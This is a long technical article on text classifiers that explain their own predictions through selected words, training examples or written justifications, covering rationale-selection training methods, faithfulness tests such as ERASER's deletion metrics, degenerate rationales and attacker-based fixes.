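# Text classifiers with built-in explanations: selected words, training examples and written justifications compared

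## What it means for a text classifier to explain itself

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text to one of a fixed set of categories. Classifiers filter spam, label product reviews as favourable or unfavourable, flag hate speech and sort legal documents. Many are neural networks, whose developers fit millions of numerical parameters to labelled examples instead of writing rules. The finished network returns a label without a reason. Some researchers build classifiers that produce a reason with each label, as part of the same computation. These models are called self-explaining or self-interpretable. The reason may be words selected from the input, similar texts from the training data, or a sentence or two of prose.

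### From text to label

A neural text classifier usually has two parts. An encoder turns the text into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers, and a small final layer turns the vector into a probability for each label. The standard example of an encoder is BERT, which Google researchers released in 2018. Its smaller version has 110 million parameters and its larger version has 340 million (*BERT*, 2018). BERT puts a special marker in front of every text and uses the output vector at that position to represent the whole text.

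In the smaller version that vector holds 768 numbers. *How to Fine-Tune BERT for Text Classification?* (2019) gives the final layer as

p(c | h) = softmax(Wh)

where h is the vector, c is a label and W is a table of learned weights with one row per label. Multiplying W by h gives every label a score. The softmax function raises the number e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the results are positive and add up to one. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 for "negative", "neutral" and "positive" become probabilities of 67, 24 and 9 percent. Training adjusts W and all the encoder's parameters together to raise the probability of the correct label. A large language model can do the same job from a written prompt, but *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) found that encoders trained in this way were at least as accurate on tasks with fixed labels, at a tenth to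 a hundredth of the running cost.

Anyone with the model can print out the 768 numbers and every multiplication that led to them, but none of the numbers comes with a meaning. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) puts it, developers specify how a network learns but not what it learns. A single unit of the network often responds to several unrelated concepts, so a high value in one position does not stand for any one thing, such as "slow service". *Towards Human-Centred Explainability Benchmarks For Text Classification* (Schlegel, Mendez-Guzman and Batista-Navarro, 2022) contrasts neural classifiers with decision trees, which are chains of yes-or-no questions that a person can follow by hand. An observer cannot tell from a neural classifier's computations what it will do with a text, or why. The same algorithm can sort reviews or detect cats in photographs,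 depending largely on the data.

### Built-in and post-hoc explanations

One of two ways to get a reason from such a model is a post-hoc explanation, which a separate procedure produces after the prediction, for a model not designed to explain itself. One popular procedure, LIME, fits a simple linear model to the classifier's behaviour near a single input. Another, the saliency map, uses calculus to estimate how much a small change to each word would alter the result.

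A built-in explanation comes from the classifier itself. In *On Behalf of the Stakeholders*, a survey of some 2,000 papers, Calderon and Reichart (2024) add the requirement that the model rely on the explanation to make its prediction. Not every built-in method meets this requirement, since their category includes models that output the label first and the explanation afterwards. They also note that such models stay partly opaque, because the component that picks the words or writes the prose is an ordinary neural network.

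Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, advise readers to treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim to be checked with the same tests as post-hoc methods. Their cautionary example is attention, the weights a network gives to different words as it combines them. Researchers had treated these weights as a ready-made explanation until several studies in 2019 cast doubt on whether they reflect how the network decides.

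### Three kinds of reason for one review

Suppose a classifier labels this restaurant review negative: "The noodles were superb, but we waited fifty minutes for a table and nobody apologised."

A classifier that explains by selected words would return the label together with its rationale, the words "waited fifty minutes" and "nobody apologised". One part of the model, the selector, picks out these words, and another part, the predictor, computes the label from them alone, without the praise for the noodles.

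A classifier that explains by training examples compares the review's vector with those of stored examples and decides from the labels of the nearest ones. It might return "Lovely curry, ruined by an hour in the queue" and "Great food, but the staff ignored us all evening", both of which a person had labelled negative. Some designs instead compare the review with prototypes, which are learned vectors that each represent a cluster of training examples. Either way, the user has to work out what the review has in common with the examples or prototypes.

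A classifier that writes a justification might produce "The reviewer enjoyed the food, but the long wait and the indifferent staff spoiled the visit." Prose can express how the parts of the review relate, here that the complaint outweighs the praise, which a list of words or a pair of reviews from the training data does not. But the format does not guarantee that the generated sentence reflects the computation that produced the label.

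This three-way division follows Ludan, Lyu and colleagues (2023) in *Interpretable-by-Design Text Understanding with Iteratively Generated Concept Bottleneck*. They object that all three kinds of explanation are only local, meaning that each explains a single prediction, whereas a global explanation covers the model's behaviour over all inputs.

The field's terminology is inconsistent. Gurrapu, Kulkarni and colleagues (2023), in *Rationalization for Explainable NLP*, use "rationale" for both selected words and generated prose. Jacovi and Goldberg, in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), argue against the term, partly because it suggests a human intention behind the selection. Using "rationale" only for words taken from the input, and "written justification" for generated prose, avoids most of the confusion.

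Explanations in ordinary language have spread quickly with large language models. In Calderon and Reichart's count of papers from 2023 and 2024, they account for 31 percent of the language-processing papers that use such models and 11 percent of those that do not. Outside the field the gap is wider, 49 percent against 6. (The category includes some selected-word methods.)

### Where influence functions belong

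Ludan and colleagues cite *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov, 2020) as an example of built-in explanation by similar training examples. But influence functions are a post-hoc method, and the training examples they return need not be similar to the input.

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted the technique from robust statistics. It estimates what would have happened to a prediction if one training example had counted for slightly more. In the form that Han and colleagues use, the influence of example i is

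∇L(prediction) · H⁻¹ ∇L(example i)

L is the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, and ∇L is the direction in which moving the parameters would increase it. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, which describes how that loss curves around the trained parameters. A positive result means that removing the example should lower the model's confidence in its prediction.

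Han and colleagues applied this method to an ordinary BERT classifier without changing its structure. Scoring 10,000 training examples for one input took about ten minutes on a single graphics card. The theory guarantees accurate scores only for strictly convex models, which are mathematically simpler, so they checked the scores by retraining the classifier. In sentiment classification, removing the tenth of the training data with the most positive influence lowered confidence by 6.0 percent on average, compared with 1.7 percent when they removed a random tenth. On the harder task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, confidence fell by 11.6 percent, and removing a random tenth made almost no difference.

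The scores therefore pick out examples that mattered in training, but the classifier does not use the scores to make its prediction and would output the same label if nobody calculated them. In one test item, the model had to decide whether "The manager was encouraged by the secretary" implies "The secretary encouraged the manager". Among the most supportive training examples was "Because you're having fun", paired with an exact copy of itself. The two items were apparently similar in that each paired sentences with overlapping words, which suggested that the model was using a shortcut. Han and colleagues contrast their method with the deep weighted averaging classifier that Card, Zhang and Smith published in 2019, which chooses a label based on the labels of the most similar training examples. That classifier's explanations are built in, and it requires a special design.

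### Faithfulness, plausibility and simulatability

An explanation's faithfulness is how accurately it represents the process that produced the prediction, and its plausibility is how convincing it is to people. Jacovi and Goldberg insist on keeping the two separate because an explanation can have either without the other.

Their later paper invents a film review: "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." Suppose that in the training data "Iran" is a more reliable sign of a negative review than "disappointed", which also appears in phrases like "not disappointed". People who highlight reasons avoid citing a country's name, and a selector trained to imitate them learns to do the same. It classifies the review as negative because of "Iran" but passes only "disappointed" to the predictor. Changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would flip the label to positive.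 The highlighted word is plausible but misrepresents how the label was chosen. It would still pass the test that Jacovi and Goldberg report the literature usually accepts for highlights, because the predictor provably received nothing else. Conversely, a classifier that decided by counting commas and highlighted them would give a faithful but unconvincing explanation.

Asking people whether an explanation looks right measures only its plausibility. People who could judge its faithfulness by eye would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Tests of faithfulness change the input instead. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026), for example, masks words and tracks how the prediction changes. An explanation is sufficient if the selected words alone lead to the same prediction, and comprehensive if removing them takes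 away the support for that prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg want faithfulness to be judged by degree. An explanation simplifies the model's process and will diverge from it on some inputs, so every method would fail a strict yes-or-no standard.

Simulatability is how well an observer who has the explanation can predict the model's output. In the simplest test, people see the input and the explanation and guess the label. An explanation can do well on this test merely by giving the label away. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) uses a harder test. An observer sees the model's answer to one question, with or without its explanation, then predicts the model's answer to a slightly altered question. A faithful explanation should make the observer's predictions more accurate.

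### What people want explanations for

How much each property matters depends on what the explanation is used for. Jacovi and Goldberg name three uses for highlighted words: disputing a decision, debugging a model and using its output as advice. All three also apply to the other kinds of explanation.

The owner of the noodle restaurant might think the review deserved a better label. After seeing the highlighted words, the owner can object that the model wrongly ignored the noodles, or can agree that the wait was the relevant part but deny that it makes the whole review negative. Both objections assume that the unselected words did not affect the label. If the selector's choice depended on a word it did not pass on, the owner would be arguing against an incorrect account of the decision. To dispute a label, the owner therefore needs an explanation that is faithful for that particular review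 and includes everything that affected the decision.

A developer who is debugging wants to know whether the model used the wrong part of the text or drew the wrong conclusion from the right part, because the repairs differ. If the model explains itself with training examples, the fault may be a mislabelled neighbour. The explanation has to be faithful when the prediction is wrong, even if that makes it look foolish. Training a selector to choose the words people would choose can hide the fault the developer is looking for, as in the "Iran" example.

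Advice is different, because the user does not know the right answer. The user may trust the model and learn from the highlight which part of the text matters, which again requires the highlight to be faithful. Or the user may trust the model more when the highlight looks sensible and less when it lands on punctuation. This second use only requires explanations to look worse when the model is wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a fictional system that highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation when it is not. People would make better decisions with it, although its highlights have nothing to do with how it reaches an answer. Better human decisions are therefore evidence that an explanation is useful as advice, but not that it would serve in a dispute. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the danger with a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend,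 along with a convincing but unfaithful reason for it.

### From human highlights to learned ones

Rationales were first used in text classification to help train classifiers. In *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) proposed that people who label a text also mark the evidence for their label, so that classifiers could learn from fewer examples. One of the three marked this evidence in 1,800 film reviews, highlighting between eight and nine phrases per review. Most of the annotators they timed took roughly twice as long when they also marked phrases.

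The training method made a copy of each review with one highlighted phrase deleted and required the classifier to be less confident about the copy than about the original. Accuracy rose from 88.5 to 92.2 percent, which removed about a third of the errors. The finished classifier was not a neural network, and it returned only a label, without reasons.

In *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) trained a model to select the words itself, using beer reviews labelled only with star ratings. The selection had to be short and coherent, and it had to suffice for the prediction. For a beer with five stars for its look, the rationale would be a phrase such as "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". They used human annotations only after training, to check the model's selections.

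## Building a classifier that predicts from selected words

Lei and colleagues' beer-review model has two neural networks that are trained together, a selector and a predictor. The predictor never receives the words that the selector drops, so those words cannot affect it directly. This guarantee is the main attraction of the design, though some newer models that highlight words don't provide it. It applies only to the predictor, since the selector still reads the whole text, and its choice of words can carry information about the words it drops.

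### The mask and its price

The selector gives every word a probability of being kept. The model then randomly keeps or drops each word according to that probability and records the choices in a mask z, a list with a 1 for each kept word and a 0 for each dropped one. If "waited" in the noodle review has a probability of 0.9 and "noodles" has 0.2, about 90% of masks will include "waited" and 20% will include "noodles". Lei and colleagues tried making each choice independently and also letting each probability depend on the choices for earlier words, which makes it easier to pick whole phrases.

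Training minimises the average of this cost over reviews and masks:

cost(z, x, y) = ‖pred(z, x) − y‖² + Ω(z)

Here x is the review, y is the reviewer's rating rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and pred(z, x) is the rating computed from the kept words. The squared error pushes the selector towards words that suffice for the prediction. (Classifiers with category labels usually replace it with cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label.) With this term alone, the selector could simply keep the entire review. The penalty Ω discourages that:

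Ω(z) = λ1‖z‖ + λ2 Σ|z_t − z_{t−1}|

‖z‖ is the number of kept words, and the sum is the number of times the mask switches between 0 and 1 from one word to the next. The developer sets the penalty weights λ1 and λ2.

Suppose λ1 is 0.1 and λ2 is 0.05. The penalty for keeping "waited fifty" is 0.3, made up of 0.2 for the two words and 0.1 for the two switches, one before the phrase and one after it. Keeping "waited" and "table" also adds 0.2 for the words, but there are four switches, so the total is 0.4. Keeping the three words "waited fifty minutes" gives the same total of 0.4. The penalty therefore favours phrases over scattered words.

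The actual penalties were much smaller, because squared errors on a scale from 0 to 1 are small. Lei and colleagues set λ1 between 0.0002 and 0.0004 and λ2 to twice λ1. At the middle setting, selecting 20 words in three phrases added a penalty of about 0.01, roughly the squared error of a good model that reads the full review.

### The 2016 beer-review result

The data were 1.5 million beer reviews from a website where users also rated each beer's appearance, smell, palate and taste, as well as the beer overall. The ratings had an average correlation of 0.64, so a model could predict the appearance rating quite well from remarks about taste. To make this harder, Lei and colleagues trained on subsets of 80,000 to 90,000 reviews in which the correlation was weaker.

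Annotators had labeled each sentence in about 1,000 other reviews with the aspect it describes. Lei and colleagues used these labels to measure precision, the share of selected words that fall in sentences about the right aspect. For appearance, their model reached 96.3 percent precision while selecting 14 percent of the words. A model that picked the words with the highest attention weights reached 80.6 percent, and a linear classifier based on single words and word pairs reached 38.3 percent, each selecting 13 percent of the words. Precision was lower for palate, at 80.2, 65.3 and 24.9 percent respectively.

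These figures show that a selector trained only on ratings can find the right part of a review, but not whether it picked the right words within a sentence or missed other relevant sentences. This kind of precision is evidence of plausibility, and any claim to faithfulness rests on the model's design. The model also predates BERT by two years and used recurrent networks, which read a text word by word.

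### Training through a yes-or-no choice

Neural networks learn from gradients. For each parameter, the training program calculates how a tiny change would affect the loss, then moves the parameter in the direction that lowers it. This works for the predictor, but the random mask blocks the calculation for the selector. If a tiny change raises the probability of keeping "waited" from 0.700 to 0.701, the mask will almost always stay the same, and so will the loss. Occasionally the word flips from dropped to kept and the loss jumps, which doesn't give a usable gradient either. The average loss over all possible masks does change smoothly, but a text of n words has 2ⁿ masks. A beer review of average length, 145 words, has more than 10⁴³, too many to compute the average directly.

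Lei and colleagues used the score-function estimate, also known as REINFORCE, which needs only a few sampled masks. It relies on the identity

∇E[cost] = E[cost · ∇log p(z | x)]

where E is the average over masks drawn from the selector, p(z | x) is the probability of drawing mask z for review x, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the selector's parameters. In practice, the program draws some masks, measures the cost of each, and makes each one less likely in proportion to its cost, so that cheap masks gain on expensive ones.

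The estimate is correct on average but very noisy. A single number scores the whole mask, so a useless word selected alongside a useful one shares the credit. *Rao-Blackwellizing the Straight-Through Gumbel-Softmax Gradient Estimator* (2020) describes the noise as prohibitive unless developers add correction terms that cancel part of it. Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, trained the 2016 design five times on single sentences from film reviews, changing only the random seed. Its F1 score, which combines precision with the share of cases found, ranged from 0.47 to 0.84.

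Gumbel-softmax, the most common alternative, lets mask values fall between 0 and 1 during training. One way to draw a random choice is to give each option a score, add noise from the Gumbel distribution and take the option with the highest total. *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (2016) replaces the last step by dividing the totals by a temperature τ and applying a softmax. If the total for "keep" is 0.5 higher than the total for "drop", the word's mask value is 0.52 at a temperature of 5 and 0.99 at a temperature of 0.1. Lowering the temperature brings the mask closer to the one the finished model will use but makes the gradients noisier, so developers usually start with a high temperature and lower it as training proceeds.

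A soft mask also weakens the guarantee, since a word with a value of 0.02 still contributes slightly to the predictor's input. The straight-through version avoids this by passing a mask of exact zeros and ones to the predictor and using the soft values only to calculate the gradient. The resulting gradient is somewhat wrong even on average, and *Beyond ReinMax* (2026) notes that lowering the temperature reduces this bias but makes the gradient noisier.

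The HardKuma distribution yields exact zeros and ones while still providing a gradient. *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables* (Bastings, Aziz and Titov, 2019) builds it from the Kumaraswamy distribution, which produces numbers between 0 and 1 and has two shape parameters that the selector predicts for each word. The method stretches the range to, for example, −0.1 to 1.1, then turns everything below 0 into 0 and everything above 1 into 1. With that range and both shape parameters at 0.5, about 16 percent of draws are exactly 0 and 21 percent exactly 1. Each draw is a fixed formula applied to a uniform random number, so the program can calculate how a change in the shape parameters would move the draws that land between 0 and 1.

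The probability of a zero also has a simple formula, so the program can compute the expected length of the selection. The developer can then set a target length, and training adjusts the penalty per word to meet it. On the beer reviews, precision for appearance rose to 98.1 percent with 13 percent of the words selected. For palate it reached 89.8 percent, compared with 80.5 percent for Bastings and colleagues' reconstruction of the 2016 model. On a five-grade sentiment test, HardKuma kept about 40 percent of the text and was right 45.8 percent of the time, compared with 42.2 percent for the score-function version and 47.4 percent for a model that used the full text.

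The drawback is that the finished model can still assign fractions to words. If a word's most likely value is between 0 and 1, the predictor receives that word at partial strength. Words at exactly 0 still have no effect, so the guarantee holds, but a plain highlight does not distinguish a word at full strength from one at a third.

### Training the two parts separately

Jain and colleagues avoid the gradient problem with a method called FRESH. They first train an ordinary classifier on full texts. A post-hoc method then scores each word's importance to that classifier, and a simple rule keeps either the k highest-scoring words or the highest-scoring run of k consecutive words. Finally, they train a new classifier on these extracts alone.

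The importance scores, like attention weights, may misrepresent the first classifier. The guarantee still holds, because the final prediction comes from a second classifier that has only ever received extracts.

Jain and colleagues compared FRESH with the two joint methods on five tasks, using BERT or a close variant as the encoder. The table shows each method's average F1 scores, using the better result from selecting either scattered words or a single run of consecutive words.

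| Task | Text kept | Full text | Score-function | HardKuma | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film-review sentences | 20% | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| Topic of news items | 20% | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| Findings of clinical trials | 10% | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Sentiment of whole film reviews | 30% | 0.95 | 0.87 | not reported | 0.94 |
| Answers to questions about a passage | 20% | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.67 |

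FRESH did better than both joint methods on every task but news topics, and its results usually varied less between seeds. On the film-review sentences, its scores ranged only from 0.80 to 0.82. But the comparison probably understates HardKuma's performance, because Jain and colleagues ran it with its published settings, which Bastings and colleagues had chosen for recurrent networks, and trained only the top two layers of the encoder. They suspect that replacing words with zeros disturbs an encoder whose lower layers cannot adapt. Both joint methods also tended to select either everything or nothing, so Jain and colleagues cut the selections to the required length before testing.

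The score-function method needed 20 trial runs per task to find workable penalty weights, and a new search for each target length. FRESH needs no such search, but it requires at least two complete rounds of training, and the selection gets no feedback from the predictor. The words that matter most to a classifier with the full text may not be the best ones for a classifier without it, and later training does not correct a poor extract. Jain and colleagues add that FRESH cannot show why it selected particular words or how the predictor used them.

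*Evidence-Anchored Overdose Death Prediction from Death Investigation Reports* (2026) still trains two models separately, one to extract the sentences that bear on a list of relevant facts and another to make the prediction. The second model receives either the extracted sentences alone or those sentences with the full report. Only the version without the full report guarantees that the prediction is based solely on the extracted sentences.

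### Length, human marks and networks

A fixed penalty per selected word controls length only indirectly, so developers have found several ways to set a target length instead. When Jain and colleagues retrained the 2016 design, they penalised length only when a selection exceeded the target. Dai and Goebel (2026), in *Learn from A Rationalist*, penalise the squared difference between the actual and target number of words, which also discourages selections that are too short.

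The right share of words to keep depends on the text. Jain and colleagues used the average length of human highlights where they had them and 20 percent elsewhere. Film-review sentences average 17 words, so 20 percent leaves about three, and FRESH scored nine F1 points lower than a classifier that read the full text. On whole reviews of more than 700 words, FRESH kept 30 percent and scored one point lower. Requiring FRESH to select a single run of words reduced its accuracy only a little and made the extracts easier to read. On the questions about passages, people rated readability at 3.7 out of 5 for single runs and 2.5 for scattered words.

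Developers can also train the selector on words that people have marked. In Jain and colleagues' tests, this helped the 2016 design considerably and FRESH slightly on clinical trials, but helped neither on the questions about passages. Marking the words takes annotators extra time, and training on them may hide what the prediction depends on, as in the "Iran" example.

Dai and Goebel object even to judging selectors against human marks. Suppose that, because of biased training data, the name of a hospital predicts a cancer diagnosis. A selector that picks the name would score badly against a doctor's marks, even though it correctly shows what the model learned and gives the doctor a reason not to rely on the prediction. They prefer to measure accuracy at a fixed selection length. This requires no human marks and does not penalise such a selector, but high accuracy does not show that a person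 could recognise the selected words as a reason.

The choice of network also affects the guarantee. An encoder such as BERT mixes information between words, so its output vector for "waited" may also reflect "superb". If the developer masked these output vectors, the kept ones would still contain information about the dropped words. The mask has to be applied to the predictor's input, before any mixing. FRESH does this by passing only the extract to the predictor, and Dai and Goebel do it by replacing the input vectors of dropped words with zeros. Both methods have to run the kept words through an encoder a second time.

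For very long texts, the selector needs larger units than words. *MIL-BERT* (Cadigan, Freitag and Yeh, 2026) cuts a text into overlapping excerpts of about 256 tokens (words or pieces of words). In the main version, the selector finds the highest-scoring excerpt for each class, and only those excerpts determine the label. To save memory, the program first processes all the excerpts without calculating gradients, then processes the selected ones again with gradients. This allowed training on collections of nearly a million tokens.

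The method set new records for detecting the political bias of news sources, assigning trigger warnings to stories, and predicting the gender and occupation of celebrities from their tweets. It did worse than earlier systems at predicting the celebrities' age and fame, and Cadigan and colleagues suggest this is because no single passage reveals either. The guarantee holds for whole excerpts, so they had to use a post-hoc method to see which words mattered within one.

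### Newer designs, with and without the guarantee

When a selector and predictor are trained together, the selector learns which words matter from the predictor's success, but the predictor cannot learn much until it receives useful words. Dai and Goebel found that small networks suffer most from this problem and used distillation to help them. They first train a large selector and predictor, called the teacher, with straight-through Gumbel-softmax, lowering the temperature from 5 to 0.1. A smaller pair then learns from both the labelled data and the teacher, by matching the teacher's predictions and its probabilities for keeping each word.

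They tested it on film reviews cut to 256 tokens, of which the models kept about a tenth. The teacher scored 91.2 percent, close to the 91.4 percent of the same network given the full text. A small version of BERT scored 88.1 percent without the teacher and 90.6 with it, and an even smaller one rose from 86.3 to 89.2. Both students beat networks of their own size given the full text, which scored 88.9 and 87.7 percent. But those networks were trained without a teacher, so the lead does not show that using fewer words improves accuracy. The students keep the guarantee because the predictor receives zeros in place of every unselected word.

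In *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*, Brinner and Zarrieß (2025) give up the guarantee that the label depends only on the selected words, in order to protect accuracy. Their single model reads the full text and outputs a label, along with a score for every word under every possible label. During training, the program makes two altered copies of the text by blending word vectors with a blank. The first copy retains mainly the high-scoring words and the second mainly the rest. The same model classifies both, and training adjusts the word scores so that the first copy yields the correct label and the second does not. The model learns to classify from the unaltered text only, so the scores are meant to describe its decisions without constraining them.

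On film reviews, the model's F1 was 0.975, compared with 0.965 for an ordinary classifier and 0.930 for the 2016 design. On 954 abstracts from invasion biology, the three scored 0.777, 0.776 and 0.753. Brinner and Zarrieß attribute the small leads over the ordinary classifier to chance. When they removed varying proportions of the highest-scoring words from the film reviews, the probability of the correct label fell by 0.85 on average, compared with 0.21 for the 2016 design. Part of that gap reflects different aims, because the 2016 design is trained to select words that are enough for the prediction. A long review often has more evidence than that, so the remaining words can still indicate the label.

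The results were worse when the model had to classify the biology abstracts from their highest-scoring words alone. The probability of the correct label fell by 0.09, whereas it rose by 0.05 for the 2016 design. The new model's label depends on every word in the text, so only tests like these can show whether its word scores are faithful. Developers would have to repeat the tests for each new task. Training also takes longer, although the finished model needs only one pass per text.

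To detect hate speech, Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025) train BERT's attention to match words that people have marked (*Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*). They add a term to the training loss that measures the squared difference between the attention weights and the human marks, and apply it only to posts labelled offensive or hateful. The words with the most attention serve as the explanation.

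On a set of 20,148 English posts, the overlap between the words the model highlighted and those people marked reached an F1 of 0.651, up from 0.506 for the best earlier model. On a stricter measure, which counts only highlights that overlap enough with a human one, the score rose from 0.222 to 0.539. Classification hardly changed, with an F1 of 0.682 compared with 0.674 for plain BERT. Among posts that mention identity groups, the model missed fewer toxic ones than plain BERT but was worse at telling toxic posts from harmless ones.

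This design does not keep the guarantee either, because the classifier still takes every word as input. The added term acts on only one of the 144 attention heads in this version of BERT. Removing the highlighted words lowered the model's confidence by 0.417, slightly less than the 0.447 drop from removing the words highlighted by plain BERT's own attention. The training made the highlights much more like human ones but did not make the prediction depend on them more.

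## Checking whether the selected words carry the decision

A selector reads the whole text, so its output can convey more than the meaning of the words it picks. Their position, number or punctuation may signal the label to the predictor, and a person looking at the highlight would not notice. The standard tests delete words and measure the change in the classifier's confidence. They catch only some of these faults, and researchers have since designed more specific tests.

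### Deleting words and measuring confidence

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) gave the deletion tests their usual form in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets in which people have marked the evidence for each label. Let m(x) be the probability that a model gives its predicted label after reading text x. Let m(r) be the probability of the same label from the rationale r alone, and m(x∖r) the probability from the text without the rationale. Then

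sufficiency = m(x) − m(r)

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x∖r)

Suppose a classifier gives the noodle review a 0.90 probability of being negative. It gives 0.85 when it sees only "waited fifty minutes" and "nobody apologised", and 0.30 when it sees only the rest of the review. Sufficiency is the drop from 0.90 to 0.85, or 0.05, and a low score is good because it means little was lost by keeping only the selected words. Comprehensiveness is the drop from 0.90 to 0.30, or 0.60, and a high score is good because it means the deleted words mattered. If the rationale were only "waited fifty minutes", the remaining complaint might keep the probability at 0.70 after those words were deleted. Comprehensiveness would then be just 0.20, although the three words did influence the prediction. A negative comprehensiveness score means that the model became more confident without the selected words.

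For models that score every word, DeYoung and colleagues delete the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent of words and average the resulting drops in the probability of the predicted class. These averages mean little without a comparison with random words. On film reviews, the average drop was 0.187 for the words LIME ranked highest, 0.129 for the words with the most attention and 0.058 for random words. When the task was to compare two sentences, keeping only the words with the most attention preserved the prediction less well than keeping random words, with sufficiency scores of 0.583 and 0.487 (lower is better).

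DeYoung and colleagues did not run these tests on classifiers with a separate selector and predictor because they regarded such models as faithful by design. They measured only how well the rationales matched the words people had marked. Testing sufficiency would add little, since every prediction already comes from the rationale alone. Testing comprehensiveness is more informative, but the predictor has never trained on the leftover words.

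That problem affects deletion tests in general. Deleting words produces a text unlike those the classifier learned from, so the classifier's confidence may fall because the text is broken rather than because the evidence is gone. Neural networks can behave unpredictably on unfamiliar inputs. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (Brinner and Zarrieß, 2023) cites image classifiers that confidently assign a category to pictures resembling random noise.

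In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) exploited this weakness. They trained a detector to distinguish complete texts, rationales, and the text that remains when a rationale is removed, then wrapped it around an ordinary classifier. The wrapper passed complete texts to the classifier, but reported full confidence in the label for rationales and none for the remaining text. On film reviews, this raised the comprehensiveness of attention-based rationales from 0.18 to 0.89, while the classifier's F1 stayed at 92.4 percent. Randomly chosen words scored 0.65 with the wrapper, compared with 0.38 for LIME's words without it.

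The experiment shows that two models can treat every real text identically and still get very different scores. A developer who trains a model to score well on these tests may therefore improve its scores without changing its rationales. The experiment does not show that published scores are inflated, because nobody would build such a wrapper by accident.

One fix is to retrain the classifier on texts with words deleted, but this tests a different model from the original. Another is to include randomly masked texts in the original training, so that inputs with missing words resemble the training data. Hsia and colleagues accept that this makes the inputs less unusual, but they see no positive argument that the resulting scores measure anything useful.

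### How a full stop comes to mean "positive"

In *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019) describe a failure they call degeneration, in which the selector and predictor settle on a trivial signal for the label, such as a full stop for positive reviews and a comma for negative ones. In their simplest example, the selector keeps only the first word of a text with one label and only the last word of a text with the other. The predictor can then be right every time, so the one-word rationale is perfectly sufficient, but it explains nothing. Measuring comprehensiveness reveals this failure, because all the real evidence is still in the unselected words.

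Yu and colleagues saw something close to this in their own experiments. One beer review complained of a cloudy liquid that "looks pretty gross". In one model, the selector received a label predicted from the full text as well as the review itself. It selected a full stop followed by "looks", and the word "no" twice. After Yu and colleagues added a penalty for leaving evidence unselected, the selected words became "cloudy", "lots", "pretty gross" and "no lacing".

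*Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) explains how a predictor can learn to rely on a full stop, even though the mark carries no information about the beer under review. The predictor learns from the selector's extracts, and the choice of extract can depend on the rest of the review. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 favourable and 1,000 unfavourable reviews, all containing full stops. Early in training, the selector happens to pass on just a full stop from 120 favourable reviews and 80 unfavourable ones. Since 60 percent of these extracts come from favourable reviews, the predictor learns to treat a full stop as weak evidence of praise. Picking full stops from favourable reviews then lowers the training loss, so the selector does it more often and the link grows stronger.

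Before selection, the pattern T is independent of the label Y, so P(Y | T) = P(Y). But the predictor learns P(Y | T, g), where g is the selector, and this probability can differ from P(Y). Cleaning the dataset would not remove the correlation, because the selector creates it.

Liu and colleagues trained a selector to keep about 10 percent of the words in reviews of beer aroma, without rewarding it for choosing useful ones. A predictor trained on these extracts still reached about 95 percent accuracy on the training data, while a predictor trained on full reviews got about 58 percent on the same extracts. They concluded that the extracts contained little real evidence and that the first predictor had learned meaningless patterns.

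The 58 percent probably understates the evidence in the extracts, since the predictor was trained on full reviews rather than scattered words. In Yu and colleagues' tests on reviews of beer appearance, a classifier trained on a random tenth of the words was right 65.7 percent of the time on new reviews, compared with 87.6 percent for one trained on full texts. Random words carry some evidence, but not enough to explain 95 percent accuracy. Liu and colleagues' predictor also did much worse on reviews outside its training data, so much of what it learned was specific to the training reviews. High training accuracy is therefore not evidence that a selector has found the right words.

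### Finding the false signal with an attacker

To detect such signals, Liu and colleagues add a third network, the attacker, which picks words that make the predictor output the wrong label. If the predictor treats a full stop as praise, the attacker can make it label almost any unfavourable review favourable by picking a full stop from the review. The attacker will rarely succeed if the predictor responds only to genuine praise, because most unfavourable reviews contain little of it. The attacker's success rate therefore indicates how much the predictor relies on patterns that occur regardless of the label.

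The attacker network also helps to remove the signal. Training alternates between the attacker and the other two networks, and the predictor must learn to give every label the same probability when it receives the attacker's words, which means 50 percent each when there are two labels. The selector then no longer earns any reward for choosing a full stop. On three beer-review tasks, attacks on the ordinary design had a high success rate, which fell with the extra training to around 50 percent, about what random guessing would produce.

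The method could also penalise a predictor for a correct judgement. The noodle review is unfavourable overall, but the attacker might pick its one piece of real praise, "The noodles were superb". Training would then push the predictor towards uncertainty about a phrase that is truly positive. Liu and colleagues reply that genuine praise occurs at least as often in favourable reviews as in unfavourable ones. Under that assumption, the predictor loses some confidence, but they prove that it still gives praise at least a 75 percent probability of being positive.

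The rationales also matched human highlights more closely. When models kept about a tenth of each review, F1 rose from 48.8 to 57.8 percent for beer appearance and from 33.5 to 47.1 percent for hotel service. F1 improved in all nine combinations of beer task and rationale length. These gains are evidence of plausibility, while the lower attack rate is more direct evidence of faithfulness. Liu and colleagues used a single random seed for all their text experiments. This is a weakness because results for the 2016 design varied considerably between seeds in Jain and colleagues' tests.

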